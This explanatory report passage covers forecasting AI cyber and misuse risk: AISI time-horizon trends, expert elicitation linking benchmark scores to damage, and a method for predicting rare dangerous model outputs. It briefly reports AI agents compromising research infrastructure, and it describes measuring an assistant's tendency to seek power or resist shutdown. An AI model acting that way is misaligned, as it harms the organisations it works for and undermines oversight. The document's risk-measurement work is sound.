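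In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

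The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It depends more on the tasks, which are the same for every model. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. But a model that could solve only 61% of all such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. The tasks therefore can't show the task length at which Mythos Preview's success rate falls below 80%.

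AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but an attacker can use more tokens, so the capped results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do. They probably also understate how fast that capability is growing, because the newest models benefit most from larger budgets.

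In a more realistic test, models attack a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts (95% interval 26% to 88%), compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5 (7% to 65%). These intervals overlap too much to establish which model is better. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

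These networks are small and undefended, and the models start with access to them. An intruder at a real company has to get in first and then avoid being noticed. AISI says its evidence does not show how the capabilities would carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

Real incidents show that some of the capability carries over. AI meaningfully helped criminals with attacks in 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised research infrastructure. But to estimate a rate from these few incidents, a forecaster would also need to know how many attempts failed and whether the targets had become easier or harder to attack.

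Defenders can use the same models, and AISI says they have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. Suppose AI doubles the number of usable flaws that attackers discover, but also lets defenders repair 60% of those flaws before anyone exploits them. The number left to exploit falls by a fifth. If defenders repaired less than half, it would rise. Either outcome could accompany the same growth in the cyber time horizon, so forecasting damage also requires forecasting how quickly defenders adopt AI.

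### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Where data on harm are missing, forecasters can ask experts to estimate how proxy measurements relate to harm. The research organisation SaferAI has developed this approach for cyberattacks. In its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts were asked about one step in a criminal group's attack on a large company, creating and installing the malware. The group was assumed to succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI.

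The experts saw tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from competitions. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI could solve. The experts worked in two separate groups, discussed their first estimates and revised them. The table shows the average revised estimates of the five experts who answered for all four of these tasks, three in group A and two in group B.

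| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are neat and isolated, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. The groups disagreed about what the benchmark scores mean, so more precise scores would not settle the disagreement.

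Discussion also brought the experts' estimates within each group closer together. On the hardest task in the table, one member of group A moved from 40% to 55%, while the other two estimated 60%. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

An example with otherwise invented numbers shows how such an estimate becomes an amount of damage. Suppose that without AI, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 large companies a year. All the steps other than malware succeed together 4% of the time, so an attack succeeds 0.04 × 0.25 = 1% of the time. At $5 million per success, the expected damage is

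100 × 20 × 0.01 × $5 million = $100 million a year

Now the groups obtain an AI that can solve the 244-minute task. If only the malware step changes, the damage rises to $232 million on group A's estimate and $132 million on group B's. If AI also raises the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage per success each by a fifth, the totals are about $400 million and $230 million respectively.

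So far the two groups disagree about one factor, by a ratio of 1.76. If they disagreed by the same ratio about all four factors in the product, their totals would differ almost tenfold.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine complete models of this kind, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They could get human estimates for only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so it needs up to 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate includes a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them.

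A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time preserves correlations between the factors, since someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack. If each of four factors is uncertain by one doubling, their product is uncertain by two doublings when the errors are independent, but by four when they are perfectly correlated.

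The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about attackers, attempts and damage also grew as the AI in question became more capable. In the combined distribution, a few very large values pull the average damage above the 75th percentile. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its standard deviation must be at least 1.9 doublings, so its 95% interval extends at least a factor of 14 from the median in either direction. That is about twice the uncertainty, in doublings, of METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6.

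For the other eight scenarios, Murray and his colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The simulated experts may also have understated the risk in the other scenarios.

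In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI available in 2025 would reduce the damage, partly because they expected unreliable tools to slow attackers down. The result was also partly a statistical artefact. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetric than those estimated for a world without AI, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, so they tend to overstate the harm. They could also understate it, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and may miss rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrations, not forecasts.

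Outcomes could still test such models. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistently collected statistics show no rise, Murray and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against the model. A predicted rise of 30% would be much harder to check because ransom payments vary widely from year to year. The biology trial indirectly tests the experts themselves. They predicted 27% and the result was 5.2%, which is a reason to distrust experts' estimates of success rates for work that nobody has yet observed.

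### Rare behaviours among many queries

Some harms come from answers that an AI model gives very rarely. A developer may see no dangerous answers in 1,000 test queries, then release the model to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting the worst case among many queries from a much smaller sample.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that doesn't produce dangerous instructions on one attempt might still produce them once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces such an output its *elicitation probability*, p. For a specific answer, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of the answer's text, without waiting for the answer to appear. Researchers can therefore estimate how likely a failure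 was even when a test produced none.

They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at how common high scores are. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

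−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k), where k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. If Q is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, then −ln Q is 13.8 for 100 queries and 9.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. For 10,000 queries, −ln Q is 6.1, which gives a worst-case probability of 0.2%. For 100,000 queries, it is 4.1, which gives 1.7%.

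The chance of getting at least one dangerous answer is higher than that, because many other queries contribute a little:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the example, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% if each of the 100,000 queries is sent once. A model can therefore be likely to fail at least once even if it is unlikely to fail on any single query.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case in sets of up to 90,000 queries and the chance of at least one dangerous answer in sets of up to 500,000. They compared the method with one that fits a lognormal distribution to the scores of all the queries instead of only the highest scores. The table shows the average size of the errors in orders of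 magnitude, where 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Most forecasts of the worst query were closer, with 72% within a factor of ten, so the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. With 900 test queries and a target of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit, which matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

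Large forecast errors are unsurprising when the line is fitted to only the ten highest values, because the standard error of its slope is roughly a third of the slope. In the example, that uncertainty alone widens the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to a range of 0.5% to 4%. The tail may also have a different shape, since the straight line holds for only one of the three shapes that extreme-value theory allows.

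Jones and colleagues also used the method on an AI assistant's choices, such as whether to seek power or resist shutdown. They varied the instructions that set the assistant's role and personality, and measured its answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the lognormal fit. When no tested instruction had pushed the probability above 50%, the cases developers most need to forecast, the average error was 14 points for the method and 18 for the lognormal fit.

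Jones and colleagues extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude at most. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking this would take an enormous number of queries.

The more serious limitation is that the test queries and the real ones must come from the same distribution. Suppose one real query in 10,000 comes from a skilled attacker and has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test of 1,000 queries drawn from real use has a 90% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the fitted line would not change, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. But about ten of the 100,000 would come from such attackers, so at least one dangerous answer would be almost certain. The forecast fails in the same way if attackers learn from earlier refusals, or if people start using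 the model for something new.

Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries but left changes in the type of query to later work. They suggest recalculating the forecast during deployment as real queries arrive. This would catch a gradual shift in how people use a model, but an attacker with a new technique could succeed before any similar query appeared in the data.

A dangerous answer also does not necessarily lead to harm. In the biology trial, participants could query models without safety classifiers as often as they liked, yet AI produced no clear increase in completed work. A forecast of rare answers estimates how often a model's safeguards will fail, but estimating the damage also requires accounting for the later steps, including what people can do with the answer.
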